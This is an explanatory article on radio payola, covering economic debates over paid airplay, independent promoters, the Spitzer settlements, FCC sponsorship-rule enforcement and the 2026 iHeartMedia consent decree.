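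Reidel (2010), in *The FCC's Anti-Payola Enforcement*, criticizes the other part of the sum, audience value. Stations sell audiences to advertisers, so this value may have little to do with how much listeners enjoy a song. He imagines a town with two listeners, one advertiser, McDonald's, and one station, which can play only one song. The listeners together value Barbra Streisand's "Evergreen" at $16 and Taylor Swift's "Fearless" at $15. But country fans eat more fast food, so McDonald's will pay $10 to advertise alongside "Fearless" and nothing to advertise alongside "Evergreen". The station owes the composer $5 whichever song it plays, so it chooses "Fearless" and makes $5 instead of losing $5.

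In this example, airplay of "Evergreen" would bring Streisand $20 in downloads, while airplay of "Fearless" would bring Swift only $1. Reidel adds up the town's gains and losses and gets a net gain of $29 for "Evergreen" and $19 for "Fearless". If composers could pay the station, Streisand would offer up to $25, while Swift and McDonald's together could offer only $16, so the station would play "Evergreen".

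Payments help the listeners here, but only by $1. Almost all of the total improvement comes from Streisand's downloads, and Reidel chose their value. If Swift had the $20 in downloads instead, payments would only give the station more reason to play "Fearless", which the listeners like less. The example proves that a ban can hurt listeners, but not how often it does.

Reidel's point about licensing is stronger. Stations buy blanket licences from ASCAP and BMI, which cover every song in the catalogue for one fee. A songwriter who would accept less money for more airplay therefore can't offer a station a lower price, but can give it a discount by paying it directly.

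### When records cost almost nothing to make

So far the number of records has been fixed, but in practice it depends on what a record costs to make. Schnidman (2024) models releases on the streaming service Spotify and assumes that labels and artists keep releasing songs until the weakest one is expected just to cover its fixed cost. Suppose the most promising record is expected to earn $10,000, the second $5,000, the third $3,333, and the nth $10,000 divided by n. Then ten records come out if making one costs $1,000, a hundred if it costs $100, and ten thousand if it costs $1, while the station still has two slots.

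This makes the slots more expensive if the new records are as promising as the existing ones, because their labels bid the price up. Suppose that labels' top offers are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and that a slot costs whatever the highest loser would have paid. The average price is $50 with five bidders and $94 with 50, so with 50 bidders nearly everything a label gains from airplay goes to the gatekeeper. But if nobody expects the new records to sell, as in the example with ten thousand records, their labels can't afford to bid and the price hardly moves.

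Someone still has to listen to them, though. Fifty three-minute singles take two and a half hours to hear, and ten thousand take 500 hours, or almost three weeks of nonstop listening.

A payment also signals more when records are cheap to make. When a record cost $1,000 to make, a disc jockey who found one on his desk knew that somebody had risked $1,000 on it. When it costs $1, as it roughly does with music that AI generates on request, he learns almost nothing from finding it there. He should expect less of a record he hasn't heard, and a payment becomes one of the few signs that anybody believes in it. Even a small fee would then screen out most records. If the disc jockey charged $10 to listen, the ten thousand records would fall to about 900. This is a fair argument for the "listening fees" that embarrassed the disc jockeys in 1960.

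A payment for airplay shows only that the payer expects to earn the money back. If that money has to come from people who hear the song and like it enough to buy it, the payment is evidence that listeners will like it. The evidence is weak if each play earns the payer a royalty whether or not anyone enjoys the song, or if enough repetition will sell almost anything. Cheaper production makes this worse in one respect. A producer with $1,000 who used to spend $900 on the recording can now spend $999 on getting it played, so airplay increasingly depends on promotion budgets.

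### Buying something you can't sue for

Coase treated payola as a price, but a price works badly when buyers can't enforce the deal. WKMH's customers could count the 114 plays and complain if some were missing. A label that secretly paid a disc jockey $350 for 114 plays might get only 40, at $8.75 each instead of about $3, and could hardly sue him. Vaudeville singers had cheated music publishers in much the same way.

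Sidak and Kronemyer use this to explain a 1986 payola scandal, when record companies were paying independent promoters to get songs on the air. The companies found it hard to specify what they were buying or to check that they had got it, and the promoters took advantage. The article's subtitle mentions "precautionary ignorance": a company that wants to be able to deny knowing about bribes can't supervise the people who pay them. Owning radio stations would have solved the problem, but FCC regulation effectively prevented that. On this account, music videos and syndicated radio programmes eventually provided some of the same benefits more cheaply.

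They proposed deregulating payola while changing the sponsorship rules to require disclosure of certain information, so that the market for hit records would work more like an organised exchange. Wright likewise argues that if hidden payments deceive listeners, the answer is to enforce disclosure more strictly and leave the payments legal. Both positions come from admirers of Coase, and neither requires secrecy. Almost everything in Coase's argument applies equally to WKMH's open sale of airtime and to secret cash payments.

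### The case against

Labels nonetheless paid for secrecy, probably because a hidden payment buys the disc jockey's apparent opinion as well as airtime. Listeners discount a commercial, but they may take a favourite disc jockey's choice as advice. Reidel quotes the economists Marie Connolly and Alan Krueger, who compare payola to a professor bribing the editor of the *American Economic Review* to publish his paper. The journal is useful because readers expect its editor to choose the best and most relevant work, and the professor exploits that expectation.

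The deception can also affect people who never listened to the station. In a 2006 settlement with Universal Music, which Wright quotes, Spitzer's office alleged that the labels bought plays to manipulate the charts, giving the public "a skewed picture" of which music was most popular. Other stations and shops that trusted the charts would then have repeated the error.

Wright doubts that listeners are so naive after a century of payola. Reidel says that the FCC itself misleads them by implying that stations would choose songs on quality if nobody paid. Both may be right about radio in general, but knowing that some songs are paid for doesn't help a listener work out which ones. A listener who can't tell has to distrust every recommendation equally, including the honest ones.

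Payola resembles a fish supplier secretly paying a waiter to recommend the cod. Senator John Pastore of Rhode Island compared it to tipping a headwaiter for a better table, but that comparison makes payola seem more innocent than it is. The diner who tips gets the table himself, and his tip doesn't mislead anyone about the food.

Disc jockeys may also have cheated their employers. Murray Rothbard, a free-market economist, wrote in an essay published by the Mises Institute (2001) that the station was the only party payola might defraud. In the second case above, if a disc jockey chose C over B and kept the $45, his station would lose $30 of advertising revenue. Maloney thinks owners knew all about the payments and didn't mind. Managers told Congress in 1960 that they had known nothing, but admitting otherwise could have put their licences at risk. If Maloney is right, the disc jockeys weren't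 stealing from the stations, but the stations were helping to deceive their listeners.

Oren Harris, who led the House hearings, said that payola drove out small firms that lacked the means to compete. Coase's reply assumes that a small label with a good record can find the money, but often it can't. A label can bid only what it has or can borrow, even if a slot is worth more to it. Many of the independents that payola supposedly helped could not have afforded the $22,000 for Chicago.

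Once payment becomes normal, gatekeepers can also demand it. William Krasilovsky and others warn, in a standard guide to the music business quoted by Reidel, that disc jockeys used to payola may keep an unpaid record off the air "no matter how good it is". Alexander's *Entry Barriers, Release Behavior, and Multi-Product Firms in the Music Recording Industry* lists payola as a keyword and models an industry in which records are cheap to make but other barriers raise newcomers' costs. In this model, as the industry becomes more concentrated, the existing firms may divide the market among themselves and release fewer new records.

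Local music is especially vulnerable to payola. American stations are licensed to serve particular communities, and Reidel notes that payola settlements often include promises to play local and independent artists. Suppose a week of airplay would sell 200 extra copies for a local band and 150 for a national act, at a profit of 25 cents each. The band can offer at most $50. The national label would earn only $37.50 from local sales, but if the airplay also helps the record climb the national chart, and that is worth another $100, the label can offer up to $137.50 and outbid the band that local listeners prefer.

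Defenders of payola can answer that listeners have plenty of other stations. A commenter on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017) argued that someone with 100 satellite and 30 ordinary stations has little reason to care how any one of them picks its songs, adding that "we don't ban payola in fruit shops". This is a good argument if the stations choose independently, but not if the same few labels are paying most of them.

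### What data could settle

Data can't settle whether a station wrongs a listener by hiding that it was paid to play a song he enjoys. Many of the other questions about payola are factual, starting with whether airplay increases record sales.

Exposure helps an individual song. UNSW BusinessThink's *How playlists shape music streaming revenue and demand* describes a study of 200,455 cases in which a song joined a single Spotify playlist and later left it. Compared with similar songs, its streams rose by 8.5 percent on average and stayed about 4 percent higher after it left.

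Airplay may not help the industry as a whole, since a play may sell one record at the expense of another. Liebowitz (2009) calls this a potential fallacy of composition. *Measuring the Impact of Radio Play on Record Sales* (Liebowitz, 2006), a preliminary study of American cities, found that radio play did not increase total record sales. It may even have reduced them, because people who can hear music free on the radio have less need to buy it, but the estimate was imprecise. If airplay didn't increase total sales, the labels' payments largely cancelled each other out. That would explain why the labels kept trying to agree to stop paying, and it would mean that payola benefits society only if it gets better songs on the air.

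The most direct evidence on that point comes from Rennhoff's *The Consequences of “Consideration Payments”* (2010, first circulated as *The Competitive Effects of “Consideration Payments”*), which uses Billboard chart data to study what happened after the 1960 law. The charts became less varied and record sales fell, as Coase might have predicted. But small labels may have found it easier to get on the air, the opposite of what Coase's argument implies.

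The drop in sales is hard to attribute to the law. In January 1961, Variety blamed a slump in singles on albums that cost only a little more, Top 40 stations that played the hits so often nobody needed to buy them, and the spread of transistor radios and tape recorders. Tastes in music were changing too. The law also allowed disclosed payments and failed to stop hidden ones, so even a perfect study of it would not show what radio sounds like without payola.

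Food manufacturers similarly pay supermarkets for shelf space. Wright reports that his own research found these payments changed which products shops stocked and where they put them, but did no tangible harm to prices, quality or variety. Unlike a shopper, who can see the rival brands on the next shelf, a radio listener never hears the record that lost its slot.

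## How payments were rerouted after 1960

After 1960, disc jockeys who hid payments risked prison, and stations began giving programme directors the job of choosing records. The programme directors drew up schedules of what each disc jockey would play and when. According to Macmillan's *Manipulating Playlists with Payola*, a textbook chapter, managers argued that disc jockeys with less say over the playlist would be less open to bribery.

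This left record promoters with fewer people to win over. The country had more than 5,000 disc jockeys in the 1950s. Salon's *Pay for play* (2001), an investigation based largely on unnamed insiders, reported that labels relied on about 1,000 large stations to create hits. Promoters therefore had roughly 1,000 programme directors to court, each in charge of a station's whole playlist rather than a few hours of it.

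Their decisions were also public. Repyneck describes how Top 40 stations sent their playlists every Tuesday night to the trade publications, which combined them into national charts. The trade called a new song on a station's playlist an "add", and an add at one station helped the song nationally. Labels had rarely been able to check what a bribed disc jockey was playing, but they could look up an add in print, so a middleman could bill for it.

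Older methods survived for a while. In 1973 Columbia Records fired its president, Clive Davis, accusing him of diverting company money to personal use. Orth reported in *The Specter of Payola ’73* that a grand jury investigating payola in cash and drugs had called Davis to testify. Grand juries in four cities later returned more than 200 counts, mainly against promoters and the staff of soul labels, according to the Ann Arbor Sun. They also charged Davis, but with income tax evasion.

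### Independent promoters and the boycotts

By the early 1980s the labels were leaving much of this work to independent promoters, outside contractors who persuaded stations to add songs. Katunich (2002), in *Time to Quit Paying the Payola Piper*, attributes the change to legal risk. Payola prosecutions were rare, and a federal court had ruled in 1975 that private parties couldn't sue under the payola sections. But plaintiffs were starting to use the federal racketeering law, RICO, which allowed triple damages, against ordinary businesses. Hiring an outsider under a vague contract became safer for a label, because a label that knew about bribes might be treated as having caused them.

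Promoters also did legitimate work. They told programme directors how a record was selling elsewhere and which listeners it might suit. One band manager told Katunich that without promoters, the manager, the label and perhaps the artist would all be calling the same station.

The labels soon resented the cost of promoters. According to a story retold on Slashdot, CBS refused to pay them for a Pink Floyd single while the band was playing sold-out shows in one city. None of the city's four big Top 40 stations would play the record. CBS rehired the promoters shortly after the last show, and the song was on the air within hours.

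Early in 1981 CBS and Warner stopped using independent promoters. Other companies had promised to follow, but instead they spent more on promoters and took a larger share of the airplay. Singles by the Who and Loverboy, which had started well, dropped off the charts. Dick Asher of CBS was struck that the promoters could remove a record that listeners seemed to like: "they actually could reach back and pull it off". CBS and Warner soon went back to the promoters and paid higher rates than before.

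The sheet-music publishers' pacts had collapsed in the same way, but the promoters could also threaten to keep a record off the air. The payola sections cover only payment for playing a record.

### The NBC report and the Isgro case

The most successful promoters belonged to a loose group of nine known as the Network, which reportedly charged the industry $60 million a year. In February 1986 NBC News reported that one of them, Joseph Isgro, had met organised-crime figures at a hotel before a rock awards dinner. It also alleged that members of the Network were offering programmers cash, drugs and prostitutes. Isgro and other promoters denied the allegations. Twelve record companies cut their ties with independent promotion firms within days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Dismisses Payola Charges Against Record Promoter Isgro*. One promoter said it was hard to imagine the industry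 "sticking together long enough to walk away from us".

The report also set off grand jury investigations. In May 1989 Ralph Tashjian, a former associate of Isgro's, became the first record promoter to plead guilty under the 1960 payola statute. He had paid programmers for airplay and sent cocaine by Federal Express to an employee of a Fresno station. The Los Angeles Times' *Promoter in Payola Case Avoids Prison Term* (1989) reports that a judge fined him $100,000 and ordered 60 days in a treatment centre and 500 hours of public service.

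That November a grand jury indicted Isgro and two others on 57 counts, including racketeering and conspiracy to distribute cocaine. In September 1990 the judge threw out the case because the lead prosecutor had concealed information that cast doubt on the government's main witness. An appeals court revived it, but in 1996 another judge dismissed it for good, ruling that the government had violated the law requiring a speedy trial. Neither dismissal settled whether Isgro had bribed anyone. By 1996 the case had gone through six prosecutors and cost an estimated $10 million.

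The prosecution did little to reduce spending on promotion. At the time of the final dismissal, the Los Angeles Times estimated that the six big record companies were spending at least $200 million a year on radio promotion. About a quarter of that still went to outside contractors.

### Following the money in Greenville

The promoters who thrived in the 1990s sent labels detailed invoices. Salon (2001) credits Jeff McClusky with pioneering exclusive deals, in which a promoter paid a station a yearly fee and its programmers discussed new songs only with him, or at least with him first. The promoter then told the labels that he had "claimed" the station and would bill them whenever it added a song.

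The Telecommunications Act of 1996 relaxed the limits on how many stations one company could own, and Clear Channel, now iHeartMedia, grew to about 1,200. Control over song selection moved further up, from programme directors to general managers, owners and regional programmers. Many promoters began taking their offers straight to the general manager or the owner.

Salon describes a hypothetical promoter in Greenville, South Carolina, then the country's 61st-largest radio market. He has six exclusive stations, and each adds three songs a week for 50 weeks, for a total of 900 adds a year. He charges the labels $1,000 per add, which was the average rate. TVT Records had set the same price for markets of this size when it promoted a single by the singer Bosson. It offered $2,000 in the 50 largest markets and $500 in the smallest.

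| Who pays whom | Amount per year | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Labels pay the promoter | $900,000 | Promotion services, at $1,000 per add |
| The promoter pays six stations | $450,000 | "Promotional support", at $75,000 per station |
| The promoter keeps | $450,000 | His income before expenses |

On these figures, half of every $1,000 a label spends on an add goes to a station. The share rises to two-thirds if the promoter pays each station $100,000, the top of the usual range for a medium-sized market.

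Only the $75,000 might require an announcement, because it goes to the station. The promoter and the station say it buys access and is not tied to any particular record. It supposedly pays for vans, T-shirts and prizes, although Salon reports that stations spent it as they liked. The label's $1,000 is clearly tied to one song, but it goes to the promoter. If these descriptions are accurate, nobody has paid the station to play anything, so it has nothing to announce.

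The sponsorship rule also covers indirect payment, which weakens this defence. A promoter could afford to pay a station $75,000 only because the songs the station added would bring in about $150,000, and both the promoter and the station knew it. One rock programmer told Salon that when a station didn't add enough of a promoter's songs, the promoter complained to the general manager. The manager then reminded the programme director that $100,000 a year was at stake, and a song the programme director hated went on the air.

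Written records could show the connection between payment and airplay more clearly. CBS News' *Modern Day Payola Alleged* describes logs, called "banks", kept by the promoter Michele Clark. One log matched songs on the Portland station KINK with the sums she had billed the labels, about $50,000 in a year. Stations could reportedly make "withdrawals" from such banks in cash or in goods such as airline tickets. If a station's balance rose each time it added a song to its playlist, it was being paid per song. Clark and KINK's programme director both said that the money did not affect what the station played.

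The 1960 law was badly suited to this arrangement because it relied on employees to report payments to managers who didn't know about them. Repyneck points out that managers probably did know when the top people at stations and labels were making the deals. For example, a general manager who had negotiated the $75,000 himself would already have known about it.

### What the labels got

Labels had to pay the promoter even when his work made no difference, as when a programmer discovered a song alone or the record was a near-certain hit such as Aerosmith's "Jaded". Coase defended payola on the grounds that labels reveal which records they believe in by offering more for them. A flat fee for every song added to a playlist doesn't reveal this. Only premiums could, as when a label offered $2,500 instead of $1,000, and some of those reflected fear of the boss more than faith in the song. A former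 head of promotion described the president of Columbia Records screaming in his office on the afternoon the week's playlist additions came in.

Once labels were paying for adds, some stations added songs without playing them much. At first they could report an add to the trade press and never play the song. After Broadcast Data Service began monitoring the major stations electronically, some responded by playing the extra songs in the early hours of the morning, which the trade called the "lunar rotation". One station took eight adds a week for four weeks at $2,000 each, producing $64,000 in invoices for songs that few people heard. Labels had to buy frequent plays separately. One $4,000 package put a song among a station's 15 most played.

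Small labels had trouble paying. A small label with an unexpected national hit could receive bills totalling almost $250,000 from promoters who had never heard the song, and they might try to get the record pulled if the label paid late. Larger labels recovered much of the cost from their artists' royalties. Dirk Lance, the bassist of Incubus, told Katunich that his band had sold three million records and then received a bill for $500,000 in independent promotion.

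In May 2001 Columbia tried a limited boycott of promoters, paying them the minimum $1,000 in large markets and nothing in small ones for the Destiny's Child single "Bootylicious". Two weeks after release, 113 pop stations had added the song, compared with 150 for the group's previous single, "Survivor", at the same stage. Some in the industry suspected retaliation. The drop of about a quarter is consistent with that explanation, but programmers may have preferred "Survivor".

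### Why broadcasters gave the system up

By 2002 the labels had joined musicians' and other trade groups in asking the FCC to revise the payola rules. O’Hara, Hensley and colleagues note in *Indie Toll Takers Taxed in Promo Squeeze* that some people saw irony in the labels asking the government to rescue them from a system they had created. Several members of Congress were also asking questions, and Senator Russ Feingold had introduced a bill.

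Cox Radio dropped the promoters in October 2002, and Clear Channel announced in April 2003 that it would let its contracts expire. Its president, Mark Mays, still denied that the company had sold airplay. Next TV's *Clear Channel bans promoters' payments* quotes him as saying the relationships "may appear to be something they're not". No court or regulator had ruled against the system, but political pressure and embarrassment were enough to end it, at least at a company of Clear Channel's size.

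Clear Channel also had less need of a middleman because, with 1,200 stations, it could negotiate for itself. Hits Daily Double reports that the company planned to work directly with the labels on contests, promotions and marketing across all its stations.

The contracts ended on 31 July 2003, after which Clear Channel's programmers could deal only with genuine label staff. Some promoters promptly took jobs at labels. According to Hits Daily Double's *Where Have All the Indies Gone?*, Capitol Records took on two promoters as employees for their calls to Clear Channel stations, while they remained independents for all other calls.

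### Selling plays openly

Stations could have sold plays to labels openly, as the Detroit station WKMH had in the 1950s, instead of having the payments rerouted. But Katunich found that stations rarely made the required announcements. According to Salon, they didn't want to interrupt the music with lines such as "The previous Ricky Martin single was paid for by Sony Records", and they wanted listeners to believe that they picked the best records.

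Competition probably also discouraged stations from announcing payments. A station that announced its payments would have sounded more corrupt than a rival that took the same money as promotional support and said nothing. Record labels had little reason to ask for announcements, because if a play was announced as paid, programmers at other stations might not have taken it as a sign that the song was catching on.

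In 2001 Clear Channel proposed selling promotion more openly, by charging labels for packages in which the station named the artist after each song. Stations usually did this for free, and a former programmer called the plan extortion, suspecting that stations would stop naming artists whose labels didn't pay. The announcement would have told listeners only who was singing. When someone pays for the play itself, the sponsorship rule requires the station to disclose that it was paid and by whom.

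European practice suggests that American law was only part of the reason payments were rerouted. Repyneck cites 1998 Billboard reports that many European countries allowed paid plays under their ordinary advertising rules. Programmers there doubted that buying airtime for a song was a good use of a label's money, and some objected to letting the highest bidder set the playlist. In Italy, stations did "present" artists in return for a logo on the record and a credit as co-publisher.

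The American rule formally allowed airplay to be bought openly. Hardly anyone bought it that way, so in practice the rule deterred open sales but not payment. In 2001, promoters were billing about $3 million a week, based on 1,000 stations each adding three songs a week at $1,000 per song. Disclosure would have discouraged payment only if the labels had believed they couldn't avoid the announcement.

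### Four ways around the rule

Labels, promoters and stations used four general types of methods, the simplest of which was to add a middleman. In principle, the disclosure rule still applies when the money goes to a middleman. In a 1966 case, clients had paid a company called General Media Associates to include material in a radio programme, and the FCC required an announcement even though the stations hadn't received the money. But each middleman adds a transaction that an investigator has to trace and connect to a play.

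Payers can also replace cash with gifts such as holidays, which still count as payment but may be harder to find. A record company's head of radio promotion told Salon that stations liked American Express gift certificates "because they can't be traced". Another source described a West Coast station that received about $15,000 in department-store gift cards to give away to listeners. The morning show gave away two cards, and managers apparently spent the rest. In Japan and Hong Kong, where payola was illegal, labels could influence programming by buying advertisements next to the music.

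Stations, like labels, can preserve deniability by keeping the decision-maker ignorant. A programme director who has never seen the promoter's contract can honestly say that he chose a song on its merits, even if his manager has pressed him to add more of that promoter's records.

The hardest method to police is exchanging money and airplay without explicitly promising one for the other. In 1979 the FCC ruled that "social exchanges between friends are not 'payola'". Katunich considers this a gaping loophole, because a promoter can befriend a programmer and give him presents without mentioning a record. Yet in 1974 the Commission had found a violation at a station where listeners sent disc jockeys small sums to get their requests played. Those listeners had paid for specific songs, whereas a promoter with a $75,000 access contract never had to name one.

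## How violations are found and punished

A song sounds the same on air whether or not a label paid for the play. Electronic monitoring services detect paid and unpaid plays in the same way, according to the New York Attorney General's *CBS Radio Settles Payola Allegations* (2006). To prove payola, an investigator needs testimony from someone who took part in the deal or documentation of it.

Rivals have a motive to complain. A songwriters' guild wrote the letter that set off the House payola hearings, and record labels tired of paying promoters asked the FCC to intervene in 2002. But a rival usually knows only that a station isn't playing its records, and may itself be paying for airplay elsewhere.

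Insiders know much more about payola than outsiders, but talking can get them into trouble. Los Angeles Times reporters interviewed seven current and former colleagues of two Sony executives for *Hitmakers Implicated in ‘Pay for Play’ Plans*. Many of their sources asked for anonymity because they feared incriminating themselves or losing their jobs.

Record labels have used airplay counts to check on stations, and investigators can use the same counts to decide where to look for payola. Fox News' *Payola Shocker* quotes a Sony memo warning disc jockeys that the company would "not pay the full rate" for a record with fewer than 75 plays at a station. High counts don't prove payola, however, because a popular record also gets many plays. The statisticians who argued over Dick Clark's playlists in 1960 faced this problem.

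### A hundred record companies

Late in 1959 the FCC asked every station to report what it had aired since November 1958 in return for undisclosed payments or gifts. The replies led the FCC to issue its notice on free records, which Congress soon overruled.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, pursued the record companies that paid for airplay. Kielbowicz and Lawson report that it filed complaints against at least 103 of them, starting in December 1959. It treated payola as anticompetitive because a label that secretly buys airplay has an advantage over one that doesn't. The FTC could act against record companies directly, whereas the FCC licensed only the stations. But for a first offence, the FTC could only order a company to stop, not fine it. By April 1961 the trade magazine Broadcasting was reporting that the FTC might drop its last payola cases.

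### The New York e-mails

The FCC rarely punished payola in the following decades. At the start of 2006, its most recent action on payola or sponsorship identification was more than five years old and consisted of two proposed fines of $4,000, according to Radio World's *Tips From the Former Chief of the FCC Enforcement Bureau*.

By then New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, had taken over. He subpoenaed four music companies in the autumn of 2004, as United Press International's *Sony BMG settles New York payola case* (2005) reports. He investigated under state laws on commercial bribery, false advertising and deceptive practices, so he didn't have to wait for the FCC. Unlike promoters in the 1950s, who had paid cash in person, their successors negotiated by e-mail, and the companies still had the messages.

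Sony BMG settled first, in July 2005, for $10 million. Spitzer published the 43-page agreement with 59 pages of e-mails and memos, according to Hits Daily Double. In one message, a Sony BMG promoter asked a programmer, "What do I have to do to get Audioslave on WKSS this week?!!?" The Moscow Times' *Sony BMG Settles for $10M in Payola Scandal* describes an alleged deal in which the company gave a San Diego programme director a 32-inch plasma television for adding Jennifer Lopez's songs. To hide the gift, the company asked her for the name and Social Security number of a fictitious contest winner.

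Some of the e-mails included prices. RBR's *Sony BMG settlement spells out radio group involvement* quotes a promoter at Epic, a Sony label, who wrote that getting the band Franz Ferdinand on the Buffalo station WKSE had cost over $4,000 in trips to Miami. The programme director then added songs by two other acts and asked for another $1,000, but settled for $750. The promoter complained of spending almost $5,000 in two weeks "for overnight airplay".

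Warner Music settled for $5 million that November, and Universal settled for more than $12 million in 2006. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Universal Fined a Record to Settle Payola Claims*, Universal's e-mails included "price sheets" for airplay in certain markets. One executive listed a laptop and concert tickets that the company had traded for plays, and added, "Looks pretty awful when you put it all together." Another allegedly forged a thank-you letter from a radio employee to disguise a bribe, but misspelled the employee's name and used a letterhead with an old area code.

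Universal had also allegedly paid a firm $3,500 to phone stations around the country and request a song by the rapper DMX. The order specified the callers' sex, race and apparent age. For $1,500, other callers posed as 12- and 13-year-olds and called Radio Disney. Sources at Universal argued that fake requests broke no law. They have a point about the sponsorship rule, since the label gives the station nothing. But the calls deceived the programmer, who might have played the song in good faith.

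The radio companies had kept records too. From 1999 to 2003, three Rochester stations owned by CBS Radio required staff to send management regular memos or spreadsheets on the money earned by adding songs to playlists. One memo from July 2001 offered "a summary of our returns from the record labels". Such memos are better evidence than a high play count because they connect the money to particular songs. They also make it hard for managers to claim ignorance. CBS Radio settled in October 2006 for $2 million, which went to music education.

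Entercom, which owned WKSE, fought Spitzer's lawsuit, but that same month a state judge refused to dismiss it. Inside Music Media's *The Hypocrisy of the Payola Settlement* puts New York's total at $30 million from the four big record companies and $6.25 million from CBS and Entercom, which implies that Entercom eventually paid about $4.25 million.

Spitzer didn't charge any individuals at Sony BMG, and said his first aim was to change how the business worked. Harry Cole, a communications lawyer, told the Los Angeles Times that such cases seldom go to trial "because they are so hard to prove". Sony BMG also had a legal argument, because commercial bribery is a wrong against an employer, and a station that sells airplay is the employer. Its general counsel maintained that paying a station itself for airplay was not payola. Spitzer replied that the money influenced airplay just as much as a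 bribe to an employee would.

Relying on e-mail also affected which payments came to light. Sources close to Spitzer's office said investigators had heard testimony about urban music stations soliciting cash, but left it out of the Universal settlement because they had no e-mails to support it. A Universal executive replied that people in that part of the business were always on their BlackBerrys, so the evidence would have turned up if it existed. But someone taking cash has reason to avoid writing about it. The published cases probably underrepresent cash relative to gifts such as televisions and airline tickets, which someone has to order and invoice.

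### The FCC follows

On the day of the Sony BMG settlement, FCC commissioner Jonathan Adelstein called for a federal investigation. He later said the scandal might be "the most widespread and flagrant violation of any FCC rules" in American broadcasting history. He had also raised the possibility of revoking licences.

The investigation ended in April 2007 with four consent decrees, settlements in which the companies made commitments and the FCC closed its inquiries. NextTV's *FCC Releases Payola Consent Decree* lists payments of $4 million from Entercom, $3.5 million from Clear Channel, $3 million from CBS Radio and $2 million from Citadel. The companies called the money a "voluntary contribution" to the Treasury. Dunbar (2007) reports in *4 radio broadcast firms fined $12.5 Million* that they had 1,653 stations between them, so the $12.5 million came to about $7,560 a station.

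The companies also had to limit gifts, train staff and appoint compliance officers. Future of Music Coalition's *It's official* (2007) adds that they had to keep a database of every item worth more than $25 they received from a record label, and that they promised over 4,000 hours of airtime to local and independent artists.

The FCC also declared that its findings raised no serious question about the companies' fitness to hold licences. In *FCC Releases Payola Consent Decree*, Eggerton called these arguably the most important lines for broadcasters. Radio World reported that Michael Copps, another commissioner, called the action "not a lethal blow" but real progress. But Paul Porter, co-founder of the watchdog group Industry Ears, told Pollstar that "a fine doesn't stop payola" and that $12 million was nothing to companies of this size.

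Most later cases were far smaller. Broadcast Law Blog's *$12,000 Consent Decree Payment Demonstrates FCC Concerns About Sponsorship Identification Policies* (2011) describes one radio broadcaster's $12,000 settlement.

### News that somebody paid for

The largest fine the FCC has proposed under the sponsorship rule, $13,376,200 in December 2017, concerned television news stories about the Huntsman Cancer Institute. Sinclair, a large owner of television stations, had signed a contract to air advertisements for the institute and develop programming about it. Some of its stations then ran stories about the institute in their newscasts without telling viewers about the contract. Broadcast Law Blog's *broadcaster liability for sponsored program* explains that the fine was so large because the FCC counted thousands of broadcasts.

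Sinclair had also made longer programmes, which it told viewers were sponsored without naming the sponsor. The institute's logo appeared just before this announcement, and the presenter thanked viewers for joining the broadcast "from the Huntsman Cancer Institute". The FCC held that these cues did not sufficiently identify the sponsor, although viewers could probably have guessed who it was.

In May 2020 Sinclair agreed to pay $48 million to close this investigation and two others, including one into its failed purchase of Tribune Media. The payment covered all three, so it doesn't show what penalty the FCC thought was right for the news stories with undisclosed sponsorship.

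The FCC had punished hidden sponsorship in news and commentary before. In 2005 the press reported that the Department of Education had paid the commentator Armstrong Williams to support the No Child Left Behind Act on the air. The FCC later fined a station that carried his syndicated television show, because the station hadn't asked whether he was receiving payments. In 2011 it fined two television stations over video news releases, prepackaged stories that companies supply free to newsrooms. One of them, produced by a carmaker, featured the company's own cars. The FCC treated the free footage itself as payment, as it had with the Kohler films.

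Paid news stories leave better evidence than paid songs. Sinclair had a written contract, and anybody could compare the institute's interests with what the stations broadcast. A listener who suspects payola because a song plays too often has no similar evidence to check.

In Australia, journalists rather than a regulator uncovered a similar affair. In 1999 the television programme *Media Watch* revealed that companies including Qantas and several banks had paid two Sydney radio hosts, John Laws and Alan Jones, for favourable comment. Laws had repeatedly criticised the banks until they started paying him. In his defence, he said that he was an entertainer and that "there isn't a hook for ethics". The regulator valued the deals at A$18 million and found 90 breaches of the industry code and five of the licence conditions of the station, 2UE.

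The regulator responded with stricter disclosure rules, and Laws began ringing a cowbell when he mentioned a sponsor. In 2004 the regulator found that Laws had broken the rules again in a deal with the telephone company Telstra, but it cleared Jones. The head of the regulator then had to resign over flattering letters he had written to Jones during an investigation. Officials first planned to charge 2UE A$10,000 for each of 13 breaches by Laws. After a legal centre objected that this was too lenient, a court fined the station A$360,000.

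### The iHeartMedia case

Sony BMG's settlement with New York still let its artists perform at events sponsored by radio stations. Critics already called this "play-ola", because stations could put on huge concerts without paying the bands. Spitzer had also published a description of an October 2004 e-mail in which a Columbia Records executive wanted stations to commit to airplay before Switchfoot would play at the stations' Christmas shows. The executive's lawyer said that his client had only been asking whether the stations were already playing the band.

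On 30 January 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee told the FCC in a letter that stations were offering artists more airtime for performing for free, with an "implicit suggestion" that artists who refused might get less. A week later, the FCC's Enforcement Bureau issued an advisory against such deals and gave an e-mail address for complaints.

The FCC then turned to iHeartMedia, formerly Clear Channel. On 24 February the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, asked the company about its country music festival in Austin, Texas. iHeart replied that airplay was "simply not part of the equation". It compared the festival's short sets to film trailers and said artists were glad to perform because the sets sold tickets and increased streaming.

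According to the FCC's *In the Matter of iHeartMedia, Inc* (2026), the Bureau formally questioned iHeart in two rounds. In May 2025 it asked whether the company had scheduled artists to perform in exchange for airplay. iHeart sent replies and documents between June and August, and again denied doing so. In February 2026 the Bureau asked whether artists who performed for little or no pay got more airplay, whether artists who declined got less or none, and whether stations had failed to make required announcements. iHeart answered in March.

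The case ended on 9 July 2026 with a consent decree under which iHeart paid no fine and did not admit any violation. The FCC dismissed the pending complaints and promised not to reopen the matter without significant new evidence. Oxenford (2026) points out in *FCC Consent Decree With iHeart Discusses how Exchanging Airplay for Discounts* that the decree identifies no instance of the company trading airplay for a performance. So the FCC either found no such trade or decided not to pursue what it had found.

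iHeart agreed to appoint a compliance officer, train its staff and set up a hotline for employees. It must also tell every artist it invites that performing will not affect airplay, and tell those who perform that they can report suspected payola directly to the FCC. These notices may encourage artists to complain, but an artist who depends on the country's largest radio company for airplay will still hesitate.

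iHeart must also publish online the name of each performer at its biggest events, such as the Jingle Ball tour, and at all its concerts in ten markets including Atlanta and Nashville. Its music stations must link to this information from their home pages and mention it on the air from time to time. The page must explain that the artist or label may help pay for the performance, and that the artist may get a "natural increase in airplay" around the event.

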